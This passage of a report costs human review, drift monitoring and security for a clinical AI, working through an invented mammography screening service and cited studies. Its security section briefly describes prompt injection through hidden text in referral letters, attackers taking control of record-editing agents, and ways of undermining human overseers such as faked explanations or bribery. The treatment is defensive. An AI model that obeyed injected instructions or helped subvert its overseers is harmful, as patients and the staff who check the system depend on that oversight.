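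Doctors who use language models show a similar pattern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training, to see either sound advice from ChatGPT-4o or advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap arose in the three flawed cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases on average. Doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

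*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% without a model to 82.6% with one. When a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 64.6% of the time. Multiplying 70.8% by 64.6% gives a catch rate of about 46% for the model's errors, probably less if the model errs on the harder questions. When the wrong advice carried a supporting citation, resistance fell from 92% to 35%. A product that adds references to make checking easier could therefore lower the catch rate.

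PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation in which doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted replies to patients. Reviewers did much better with speech-recognition notes. A study cited in *For the record* found that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. This may be because clinicians who were present at a consultation can compare the notes with their own memory, although *For the record* warns that omissions remain hard to spot.

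*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that doctors can improve on bad advice. The study gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases in which an AI recommended fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Review therefore removed about 36% of the AI's suboptimal choices, after subtracting any cases where physicians replaced good advice with a worse treatment. When the AI's suggestion was poor, many physicians moved to a treatment close to it. Physicians without any AI chose optimally 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly worse, so the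 experiment supports reviewing this AI's advice more strongly than it supports buying the AI.

### Errors in an agent's record of its steps

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and usually give the user a record of what they did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

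In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

In the second, participants judged finished tasks using one of three summaries. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

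The third study compared the standard record with a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. With the new interface, participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, and overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The averages for each group of answers imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that users of the standard record had rejected. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface. A hospital that surveyed its reviewers would have concluded that the new interface made review more effective, even though it apparently did not help them catch more errors.

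The next table applies the catch rates from these studies to the screening service. The tasks differ too much for any of the rates to serve as a forecast, but the range is informative.

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Net value of a $6 review (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | −$2.04 |
| Lung pathology | At most 23% | −$1.50 at best |
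| AI-drafted replies to patients | 33% | $0.67 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers (Dratsch and colleagues) | 46% | $3.10 |
| Agent's record of its steps | 54% | $4.83 |
| Speech-recognition notes | 88% | $11.55 |

Hospitals can raise the catch rate, usually at some cost. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Asking specialists to read each image first would avoid this, but it would take five minutes an image and cost $15, the same as reading without AI. Warnings are cheaper, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them in a trial of 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of ratings from three other language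 models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. In the screening service, each ten-point rise in the catch rate is worth $2 an image, or $100,000 a year.

### Correct outputs that reviewers overturn

Reviewers also sometimes overturn correct outputs. Suppose that specialists in the screening service overturn 0.2% of the AI's correct outputs, about 100 a year, and that each of these errors costs $1,000 in needless tests and worry. The errors then cost about $2 per image, which lowers the net value of review at a 60% catch rate from $6 to $4 per image and raises the break-even catch rate from 30% to 40%. If specialists overturned 0.6% of correct outputs, review at a 60% catch rate would have no net value.

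Mistakes of this kind matter more as the AI improves, because fewer of its outputs need correcting. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at children with brittle bones and found 86 disagreements between the AI and most of the radiologists, of which the radiologists were right in 76 and the AI in 10. A more accurate AI could easily be right in most disagreements. Medical Economics cites research in which people, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate.

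*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives figures for both kinds of effect. Two radiologists and an AI found 115 cancers. One radiologist and the AI would have found 110 or 111, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the second radiologist also raised the number of women recalled for tests from 704 to 838. If one radiologist and the AI would have found 110 cancers, each extra cancer found came with about 26 needless recalls. The second reading is worthwhile only if finding one cancer sooner is worth more than those recalls and the radiologist's time.

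Researchers sometimes subtract the rate at which reviewers spoil right answers from the rate at which they correct wrong ones. This can mislead because the two rates apply to different numbers of cases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) defines net benefit as the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected with AI minus the share of right ones that they spoiled, and finds it positive for every specialist. If a specialist is right 90% of the time, corrects 20% of wrong diagnoses and spoils 5% of right ones, the net benefit is plus 15 percentage points. Yet out of 100 patients, the specialist corrects two diagnoses and spoils 4.5. The value formula avoids this problem by weighting each rate by the share of cases it applies to.

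### Loss of skill

A reviewer who seldom reads images unaided may become worse at it, and so catch fewer of the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, detected growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

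A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the rate stayed between 27% and 28%. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. However, each doctor aimed for only about 100 procedures with the AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer afterwards. The trial therefore cannot rule out a modest loss of skill, or a larger one after years of use.

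Working with AI may also improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with an AI safety check learned to avoid common mistakes before it alerted them. The tool commented after clinicians had made their own decisions, which may preserve skill better than asking them to approve a finished answer.

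Evaluators can account for skill loss by letting the catch rate change over time. If the catch rate in the screening service fell by the same proportion as detection in Poland, it would drop from 60% to about 47%. The net value of review would fall from $6 an image to about $3.50, before counting wrongly overturned outputs. If the catch rate instead fell by a tenth each year, review would be worth about $957,000 over five years, instead of $1.5 million. Specialists could keep in practice by reading 1,000 images a year without the AI. Replacing $6 checks with $15 readings would cost an extra $9,000 a year. The practice would cover that cost if it kept the catch rate 0.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be.

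### When the catch rate is unknown

Few hospitals will know their own catch rate before they buy an AI, so an evaluation should calculate the break-even catch rate, compare it with evidence from similar tasks, and show the result across the plausible range of catch rates. It should not assume that reviewers catch everything, or substitute the accuracy of specialists who read without AI.

Whether review is worth adding to the AI is a separate question from whether the reviewed AI is better than the specialists it replaces. The second depends on the specialists' own mistakes. Suppose that specialists reading alone let through 80 harmful errors a year and raise 100 false alarms, the same as the AI with full review at a 60% catch rate. Suppose also that the 30% of images chosen for selective review contain 60% of the AI's harmful errors, and that reviewers catch 60% of those.

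| Illustrative figures per year | AI alone | Selective review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving after paying for review | $433,600 | $253,600 | $133,600 |
| Harmful errors that reach patients | 200 | 128 | 80 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Harm in excess of the specialists' $500,000 | $500,000 | $170,000 | $0 |
| Net benefit compared with specialists | −$66,400 | $83,600 | $133,600 |

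Using the AI alone saves the most money but is the worst choice. Selective review would beat full review only if the selected images contained more than about 68% of the harmful errors.

Full review is worth adding to the AI if the catch rate is above 40%, but the reviewed AI beats the specialists only if the rate is above about 47%. At 45%, an analyst who asked only whether review was worth its cost would approve the review, although the hospital would do better to keep its specialists and not use the AI.

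Since published catch rates fall on both sides of 47%, the hospital should measure its own before it commits. If reviewers corrected 60 of 100 images with planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, high enough to favour the reviewed AI. The test would cost about $600 in specialist time, plus the work of preparing the images.

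## Costing monitoring after deployment

A hospital may measure its AI's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate before launch, but either rate can change later. The University of Pennsylvania Health System used an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, to remind doctors to discuss patients' wishes for treatment and the end of life. The algorithm became 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said that it failed hundreds of times to remind doctors to have these discussions. A routine check uncovered the problem. An evaluation should include the cost of such checks and estimate how much harm they prevent.

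### Which tasks to cost

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care divides monitoring into three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs without errors, including after changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Performance covers whether the output stays accurate as patients and practice change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each measure, a plan states when staff review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. An analyst can turn the plan into a budget by estimating how long each review takes and what the staff's time costs.

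The budget also needs the work that comes before launch, at each update and when the hospital stops using the AI.

| Task | What staff do | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Compare the AI with expert labels on the hospital's own patients | Once, before launch |
| System integrity | Track uptime, response times and failed data transfers | Mostly fixed, partly automated |
| Performance | Compare a sample of outputs with expert labels | Rises with the number of cases sampled |
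| Impact | Check whether clinicians act on the output and patients benefit | Fixed analysis, often a long wait for outcomes |
| Committee time | Approve the launch, read reports, decide on changes | Per meeting, shared between tools |
| Updates | Repeat the tests when the supplier changes the software | Per update |
| Withdrawal | Export data, retrain staff, restore the old way of working | Once, at the end |

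*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors ChatEHR, its software for applying language models to patient records. Staff log errors and response times for each automated task. They also periodically extract the records of a few test patients again and compare them with the original extracts, because a difference can reveal a fault in the data feed. Clinicians mark whether they agree with the output, and staff add these judgements to a reference set that they rerun whenever a model changes. To judge impact, the team tracks measures such as the share of flagged patients who receive the recommended follow-up, the time saved and the running cost.

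Someone has to own each of these tasks. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend a deployment team that includes one person who knows the clinical work and another who knows the tool, overseen by a separate governance team. A hospital that buys its AI from a supplier still needs its own technical owner. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that assign a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional to each model, but says most health systems lack the staff or money for full monitoring.

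Responding to a problem also takes time. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a case at UW Health in Wisconsin, which uses AI to draft notes. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring revealed the fall, and staff then redesigned the template and retrained users. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* lists other responses, such as tracing the cause, having a second person read the cases and replacing the model. If a budget covers a dashboard but not this work, staff won't have time to act on the warnings.

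Withdrawal costs are the easiest to forget. Wang and Wang describe a hospital chatbot in Southeast Asia that launched in December 2023 and closed in February 2025, after low use and overlap with other systems prompted a review of its costs and benefits. Nobody published what closing it cost. Withdrawal can also mean working without the AI for a time. If the invented screening service paused its AI for a month, specialists would spend 5 minutes on each image instead of 2, and the extra time would cost about $37,500.

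### What hospitals have published about the effort

The best-known figure comes from Stanford. Nigam Shah, its chief data scientist, told KFF Health News, which produced the Scientific American article, that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. The original paper, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), shows that 115 hours is the average for one clinical setting. The audits took 145 hours in primary care, 88 on the cancer wards and 111 in general hospital medicine. That is 344 hours in all, so a hospital that budgeted 115 for the whole exercise would have a third of the time it needed.

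The models estimated patients' risk of dying, to help staff decide whom to approach about advance care planning. To avoid waiting a year or more for outcomes, the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within that time. Clinicians needed only a minute or two per patient, so giving and recording the answers took about 9 of the audit's 115 hours. Data analysis took 48 hours, asking clinicians to take part took 24, and organising a gift of chocolates for those asked took another 24. The researchers think they could repeat an audit in 75 hours, because they would not have to redraft the code and presentations. A cost estimate that included only the clinicians' labelling time would leave out more than nine tenths of the work.

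The audits also found faults that an overall average would hide. On the cancer wards, one model flagged 27% of the patients clinicians considered at risk, but only 2 of 22 in one group of Hispanic patients. Checking each group separately needs a larger sample, which raises the cost.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Hyperscribe, an AI agent that turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's record. The largest cost was writing the criteria for marking the agent's output. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing criteria for 823 cases. Their rate works out at $100 an hour, so their time cost about $92,000, compared with $25,300 for all the computing. The researchers put the cost at $29.50 for each set of criteria written by a clinician and about $0.02 for a set written by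 a language model.

The 1,000-fold gap applies to only one step, so it does not mean that monitoring can become 1,000 times cheaper. Someone still has to establish that the model's criteria are good enough. If the same kind of model writes both the criteria and the notes, the criteria may fail to catch what the notes omit. The clinicians' criteria can also be reused, and once they exist, testing a new version of Hyperscribe costs about $3,600 in computing. The clinicians' time adds about $13,000 per version when spread over the seven versions tested, and would add about $3,300 per version over 28.

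Other published figures cover fragments of the work:

- *FLARE* (2026) estimates about 8,800 Canadian dollars for the test data used in developing an AI that finds blocked brain arteries. Some of the inputs are assumptions.
- Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, describe a health system that gave an AI note-taker to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user. A ten-person team supported it. If all ten worked on it full time at $100,000 a year, support would cost about $417 per clinician.
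- Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that security and governance review took the first four months of 2026 at Duke, while early users kept their access. They do not give the hours. The median computing cost of a search fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, so a cost measured in a pilot can soon be out of date.

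There is little evidence on what monitoring costs. Wang and Wang examined 12 groups of hospital deployments and the wider literature on monitoring, and found no cost estimate that another hospital could adopt. One reason is that many hospitals do little monitoring. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning reported monitoring it after launch. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a post-launch surveillance plan. A hospital can borrow the task lists from Stanford and Duke, but it has to measure how long the tasks take its own staff.

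### How many images to re-read

Suppose that 5% of the images in the screening service show disease and the AI flags 90% of these, so its sensitivity is 90%. Each month a specialist re-reads 200 randomly chosen images without seeing the AI's answer. At $15 an image, this costs $36,000 a year.

About 10 of the 200 images show disease, and the AI misses one of them on average. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses two on average. One extra miss a month is hard to tell from chance, because an AI with unchanged sensitivity would miss two or more in 26% of months, and the worsened AI would miss one or none in 38%.

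The hospital therefore needs a rule for when to investigate, and a rule that detects the fall sooner will also cause more false alarms. If staff investigate whenever the sample contains three or more misses, they have a 32% chance of noticing the fall each month and take 3.1 months on average, but they also investigate an AI that hasn't got worse about once every 14 months. If they wait for four misses, false alarms come only once in six and a half years, but noticing the fall takes 8.3 months on average.

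Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a statistical test with stated error rates. The test asks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount the hospital chose in advance. For a rise in the miss rate from m₀ to m₁, a standard formula gives the number of diseased images needed:

n = [(1.645 × √(m₀(1 − m₀)) + 0.842 × √(m₁(1 − m₁))) ÷ (m₁ − m₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With m₀ = 0.1 and m₁ = 0.2, n is about 69. The screening service would need nearly seven months to collect that many at 10 a month. If only 1% of images showed disease, it would need almost three years.

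The Stanford audits also needed more patients when the condition was rarer. To compare predicted with actual numbers of cases at a fixed precision, Lu and colleagues needed 19 patients where 70% had the condition, 66 where 40% had it and 176 where 20% had it. The same calculation gives about 840 patients where 5% have it.

Sensitivity is estimated from the diseased images, so the cheapest way to improve the estimate is to include more of them. The table assumes that staff can raise the share of diseased images in the sample from 5% to 25%.

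| Illustrative monthly sample | Diseased images | Cost per year | Misses that trigger an investigation | Average time to notice the fall | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random images | 10 | $36,000 | 3 | 3.1 months | 14 months |
| 1,000 random images | 50 | $180,000 | 9 | 1.4 months | 17 months |
| 200 images, a quarter diseased | 50 | $36,000 | 9 | 1.4 months | 17 months |
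| 40 images, a quarter diseased | 10 | $7,200 | 3 | 3.1 months | 14 months |

Diseased images are hard to find without relying on the AI. If staff chose only from images the AI flagged, they would never find a miss. They could choose images it scored just below its cut-off, but would then overlook its confident errors, so part of the sample should stay random. They could also use diagnoses confirmed by later tests, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that these arrive late, if at all. If confirmation takes three months, the richer sample reveals the fall after 4.4 months, later than random re-reading does.

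Some methods need no expert labels. Stanford HAI describes a system that compares an AI for detecting brain bleeds with five other models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This costs little per scan, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Another method, a control chart called CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time until the total crosses a limit. Unlike the rule of three misses, it keeps the evidence from earlier months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites several studies that use CUSUM to monitor clinical AI.

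Full review also produces monitoring data at almost no extra cost. On the earlier assumptions, reviewers in the screening service change about 18 reports a month, including some that were correct. If the AI's harmful errors doubled and reviewers still caught 60% of them, they would change about 28. Staff who investigated whenever the monthly total reached 27 would notice the doubling in 1.6 months on average, sooner than with the $36,000 sample. Only random re-reading would check for errors that both the AI and the reviewer miss. Without full review, there are no corrections to count for some or all of the images.

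### What earlier detection is worth

The benefit of monitoring is the harm it prevents by shortening the time that a fault lasts. Without review costs or other changes, the expected yearly loss from drift is:

Expected loss = d × T × N × l

- d is the number of times a year that drift occurs.
- T is the time from the start of the drift to its correction, in years.
- N is the number of cases a year.
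- l is the extra loss per case while the drift lasts.

Monitoring reduces T. It is worthwhile if the resulting fall in the expected loss exceeds what the monitoring costs.

In the screening service, a sensitivity of 90% means 250 missed cases a year. If 200 of these are harmful, which matches the error rate used earlier, a fall in sensitivity to 80% doubles the harmful misses to 400. If nobody checks the AI, the extra 200 errors cost $1 million a year, or $20 an image. If specialists review every image and catch 60% of the errors, the remaining extra errors cost $8 an image.

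Suppose also that clinicians would notice the problem by themselves after 12 months, and that the monthly sample reduces this to 3.1 months. The next table shows how often drift of this size would have to occur for monitoring to repay the screening service's monitoring budget of $130,000 a year.

| Illustrative figures | AI alone | Selective review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful errors reaching patients, per year of drift | 200 | 128 | 80 |
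| Loss per month of drift | $83,300 | $53,300 | $33,300 |
| Loss avoided by noticing 8.9 months sooner | $742,000 | $475,000 | $297,000 |
| Monitoring breaks even if drift occurs once every | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |

The same monitoring budget is harder to justify where specialists already check every image, because review and monitoring partly substitute for each other. The break-even test is strict because the budget also pays for finding outages and data faults, and the table leaves out what those cost.

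There is no published figure for how often a clinical AI drifts this badly. The cases at Pennsylvania and UW Health show that large falls in performance happen, but estimating a rate requires knowing how many other systems stayed stable. A hospital can still use the break-even frequency to see how common such drift would have to be for monitoring to be worth its cost.

Cheap monitoring can be worthless on this measure. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a senior informatics doctor recalled settling for yearly checks because staff had been checking nothing. Checking one sample of 200 images a year would cost the screening service only $3,000 a year. Each check would have a 32% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity, so detection would take about 2.6 years on average. Clinicians would usually have noticed first, so the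 checks would prevent little harm and might give the hospital false confidence.

Slow decisions can also waste good monitoring. T runs until someone corrects the fault, so each month a committee spends deciding costs $33,300, even with full review.

### Monitoring one model across many uses

A hospital may use one language model to draft discharge summaries, take notes and write instructions for patients. Monitoring each use separately would cost more with every use added. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarising or translating, and pooling the results from every task that relies on the same capability.

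A model trained on one hospital's patients to predict sepsis will drift, getting worse as those patients change. A general-purpose model was not trained for that task or those patients, so there is no reason to expect the same steady decline. Its behaviour can still change because of a new prompt, new medical knowledge or a supplier's update, and one such change may affect many tasks at once.

In the researchers' example, the summaries produced in three tasks occasionally omit information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern within a single task. Looking at the errors from all three together shows that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so the same fix, shortening the input, works for all three.

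Pooling checks across tasks can save a lot of money. Suppose a hospital needs to check 300 summaries a month to notice a rise in omissions, and each check costs $6. Checking ten summarising tasks separately would cost $216,000 a year, while a pooled sample of 300 a month would cost $21,600. But the pooled sample works as well only if all ten tasks share the fault. If only one task has gone wrong, just 30 of the 300 summaries come from it, and staff will take much longer to notice.

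Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. For the rest, they suggest that a second model screen outputs often and cheaply and that people review what it flags, although the second model needs checking too. They also want hospitals that use the same model to pool their findings, which would spread the cost further. Their paper proposes this approach but does not measure the savings. The image reader in the screening service does one task, so pooling within the hospital would help little, but pooling with other hospitals that use the same product could help.

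### Dividing shared costs

Committees and analysts usually serve several tools, and dividing their cost differently can change whether a tool looks worthwhile. Suppose the hospital's AI committee costs $70,000 a year and oversees five tools, including the image reader. Together the tools handle 400,000 cases a year.

| Way of dividing the cost | Calculation | Image reader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $70,000 ÷ 5 | $14,000 |
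| By volume | 50,000 of 400,000 cases | $8,750 |
| Extra cost only | 10 members × 10 more minutes a month × $3 | $3,600 |

When deciding whether to add one tool, the hospital should count only the extra cost, because it pays for the rest of the committee either way. The extra cost should include the opportunity cost of the staff's time. It can also rise sharply from one tool to the next. An analyst with spare hours can take on a fifth tool at little cost, but a sixth may require a new post.

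The programme as a whole is worthwhile only if its total savings cover its total costs, including those that stay the same however many tools there are. Suppose each tool adds $3,600 to the committee's costs and the other $52,000 is fixed. If each of the five tools saves $8,000 a year after its own extra costs, each is worth adding when judged alone. Together, though, they save $40,000 a year, which is less than the fixed costs, so the hospital loses $12,000.

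Equal shares can mislead in the other direction. A tool with 1,000 cases a year would be charged $14 a case for the committee alone, and the hospital might reject it even though adding it would save money. Dividing the cost by volume avoids this but assumes that every case needs the same oversight. A busy appointment scheduler would be charged for most of the committee's time even if the members spent their meetings on the image reader.

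### Monitoring that the supplier's fee already covers

Analysts can double-count a supplier's monitoring, just as they can its maintenance. They can avoid this by recording who does each task in the contract and whether the fee covers it. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that contracts state which monitoring duties fall to the supplier and which to the hospital.

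The supplier can usually track uptime, software errors and results across all its customers more easily than the hospital can. Its average can hide a fall in accuracy at one hospital with a new scanner, so the hospital should still pay for local accuracy checks. The screening service already spends $50,000 a year on technical support, and if that contract covers uptime and error logs, the analyst should leave them out of the budget.

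### Monitoring costs in the screening service

The invented service budgets for the following.

| Illustrative figures | Once | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing against expert labels | $120,000 | |
| Re-reading 2,400 images at $15 | | $36,000 |
| Half-time analyst | | $80,000 |
| Share of committee time | | $14,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $130,000 |

The $300,000 already charged for installation covers connecting the AI and checking that it runs properly on local images. The $120,000 pays for a separate study of its accuracy: $60,000 for specialists to read 4,000 images and $60,000 for planning and analysis. About 200 of those images would show disease, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 4 percentage points and so provide the baseline needed for comparison with later samples. The half-time analyst has about 630 hours a year, enough for five to six audits of Stanford's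 average size.

The $120,000 is equivalent to about $26,600 a year over the system's five years, which brings the total cost of monitoring to $156,600 a year, or $3.13 an image. With full review, this turns the AI's advantage over the specialists from $133,600 a year into a loss of $23,000. With selective review, the hospital still spends $97,000 less than it does now, but the extra harm to patients is valued at $170,000.

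The result for full review is close enough that the choice of monitoring can determine whether the AI comes out ahead. If the hospital relied on reviewers' corrections to reveal drift and dropped the monthly re-reading, it would save $36,000 and the AI would come out $13,000 ahead. But it would then have no regular check on the errors its reviewers miss.

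## Costing security and the incidents that get through

The screening service's running total still leaves out the cost of protecting the AI from attack, and the losses from attacks that succeed anyway.

### Controls, readiness and expected loss

The yearly cost of security has three parts:

Security cost = controls + readiness + (p × L)

- Controls prevent or detect incidents. They include limits on who can reach the system, logs of what it does, testing, patches (updates that fix known flaws) and checks on suppliers.
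- Readiness is the ability to respond and recover. It includes backups, specialists on call and rehearsals of working without the system.
- p is the chance in a year that an incident happens despite both.
- L is the loss if it does, including the work of investigating the incident and restoring the system.

The hospital pays for readiness every year but pays for the response only after an incident. An analyst who enters restoration work in the yearly budget and again in L counts it twice. Counting both the insurance premium and the full insured loss is a similar mistake. If an insurer would pay $1 million of a $1.5 million loss, the hospital's own loss is $500,000, and the premium is a yearly cost.

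The figures for p and for controls have to describe the same hospital, because spending on controls is part of why well-defended hospitals have low incident rates.

### What the AI adds to existing security

To find the AI's share of security spending, the analyst can list the hospital's controls and ask the security team what each would cost with and without the AI. For the invented screening service, the answers might look like this.

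| Illustrative yearly spending | Without the AI | With the AI | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | $200,000 | $210,000 | $10,000 |
| Storing and reading logs | $300,000 | $318,000 | $18,000 |
| Patching and retesting | $150,000 | $164,000 | $14,000 |
| Supplier checks | $40,000 | $48,000 | $8,000 |
| Backups, on-call help, rehearsals | $110,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $860,000 | $60,000 |

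The hospital also pays $50,000 once to test the AI's defences before launch, equivalent to about $11,100 a year over five years. If the AI replaced an older system, the analyst would subtract what the hospital no longer spends on protecting the old one.

The expected loss should likewise be counted only as the increase the AI causes. Suppose a hospital without the AI has a 3% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $10 million, for an expected loss of $300,000 a year. If the AI raises the chance to 3.2%, it adds $20,000 to that loss. If the hospital also comes to depend on the AI, so that the same attack would cost $10.5 million, the total increase is $36,000.

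Legal duties affect which security work counts as an extra cost of an AI deployment. *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in the Federal Register, would tighten security requirements under HIPAA, the US law that protects patients' data. An organisation would have to keep a written inventory of its technology, and HHS would expect the inventory to include AI software that handles patient data. The organisation's risk analysis would have to consider how much patient data the AI can reach, who receives the data and who sees the output. The hours spent on this work for the AI would count as a cost of the deployment. If a law already requires a hospital to test all its networks every year, only the extra hours spent testing the AI count.

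### Where an AI opens new exposures

When a supplier runs the AI, patient data often leaves the hospital, so a breach at the supplier can expose images that the hospital protected well. A breach at one US supplier, the claims processor Change Healthcare, affected 190 million of the roughly 270 million people hit by health-data breaches in 2024, according to Digital Health Insights' *Providers oppose proposed changes to HIPAA Security Rule* (2026). That breach did not involve a clinical AI, but it indicates how much damage a breach at one shared supplier can cause. Hospitals can reduce this risk by checking suppliers, sending them less data and requiring them to delete it.

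Systems built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats hidden text in a referral letter or web page as an instruction. An image reader that returns only a score is much less exposed than software that reads free text and acts on it.

The potential damage grows with what the system can do. If an AI agent can search records, change them and send messages, an attacker who gains control of it can do the same. The hospital can narrow the agent's permissions, log its actions and require a person to approve the risky ones, all of which take staff time.

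The people who oversee an AI can also become targets. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) traces how information moves between an AI, its overseers, their software and their managers to find points of attack. Overseers need good information, the power to intervene, control over their own actions and the right intentions. An attacker could undermine any of these, for example by manipulating the explanations overseers see, threatening or bribing them, or getting a job as one of them.

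The threat model gives no probabilities, but it affects how an analyst should estimate L. The 60% catch rate assumed for the screening service applies to ordinary errors. An attacker who altered both the AI's reports and the images on the reviewers' screens could reduce that rate to nearly zero, so an analyst should not use the 60% rate to estimate the loss from an attack.

Public concern is a poor guide to how much to spend on each exposure. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts about these concerns. About 32% of the posts discussed human oversight and 7% discussed security vulnerabilities. These shares reflect what people discuss and don't measure how often attacks happen.

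### The US estimate for stricter rules

HHS's proposal would require encryption, a second proof of identity at login, separate network segments and yearly penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. HHS estimates it would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. Dividing the first-year cost by the number of organisations gives the average cost per organisation.

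| | First-year cost | Organisations | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers, insurers and their suppliers | $4,655 million | 1,822,600 | About $2,550 |
| Employers that sponsor health plans | $4,659 million | 742,411 | About $6,280 |

Half of the $9 billion would therefore fall on employers. The tasks that apply to a healthcare provider add up to 19.5 hours of work, costing about $2,400. Using HHS's highest estimate for every task raises the total to only about $4,000.

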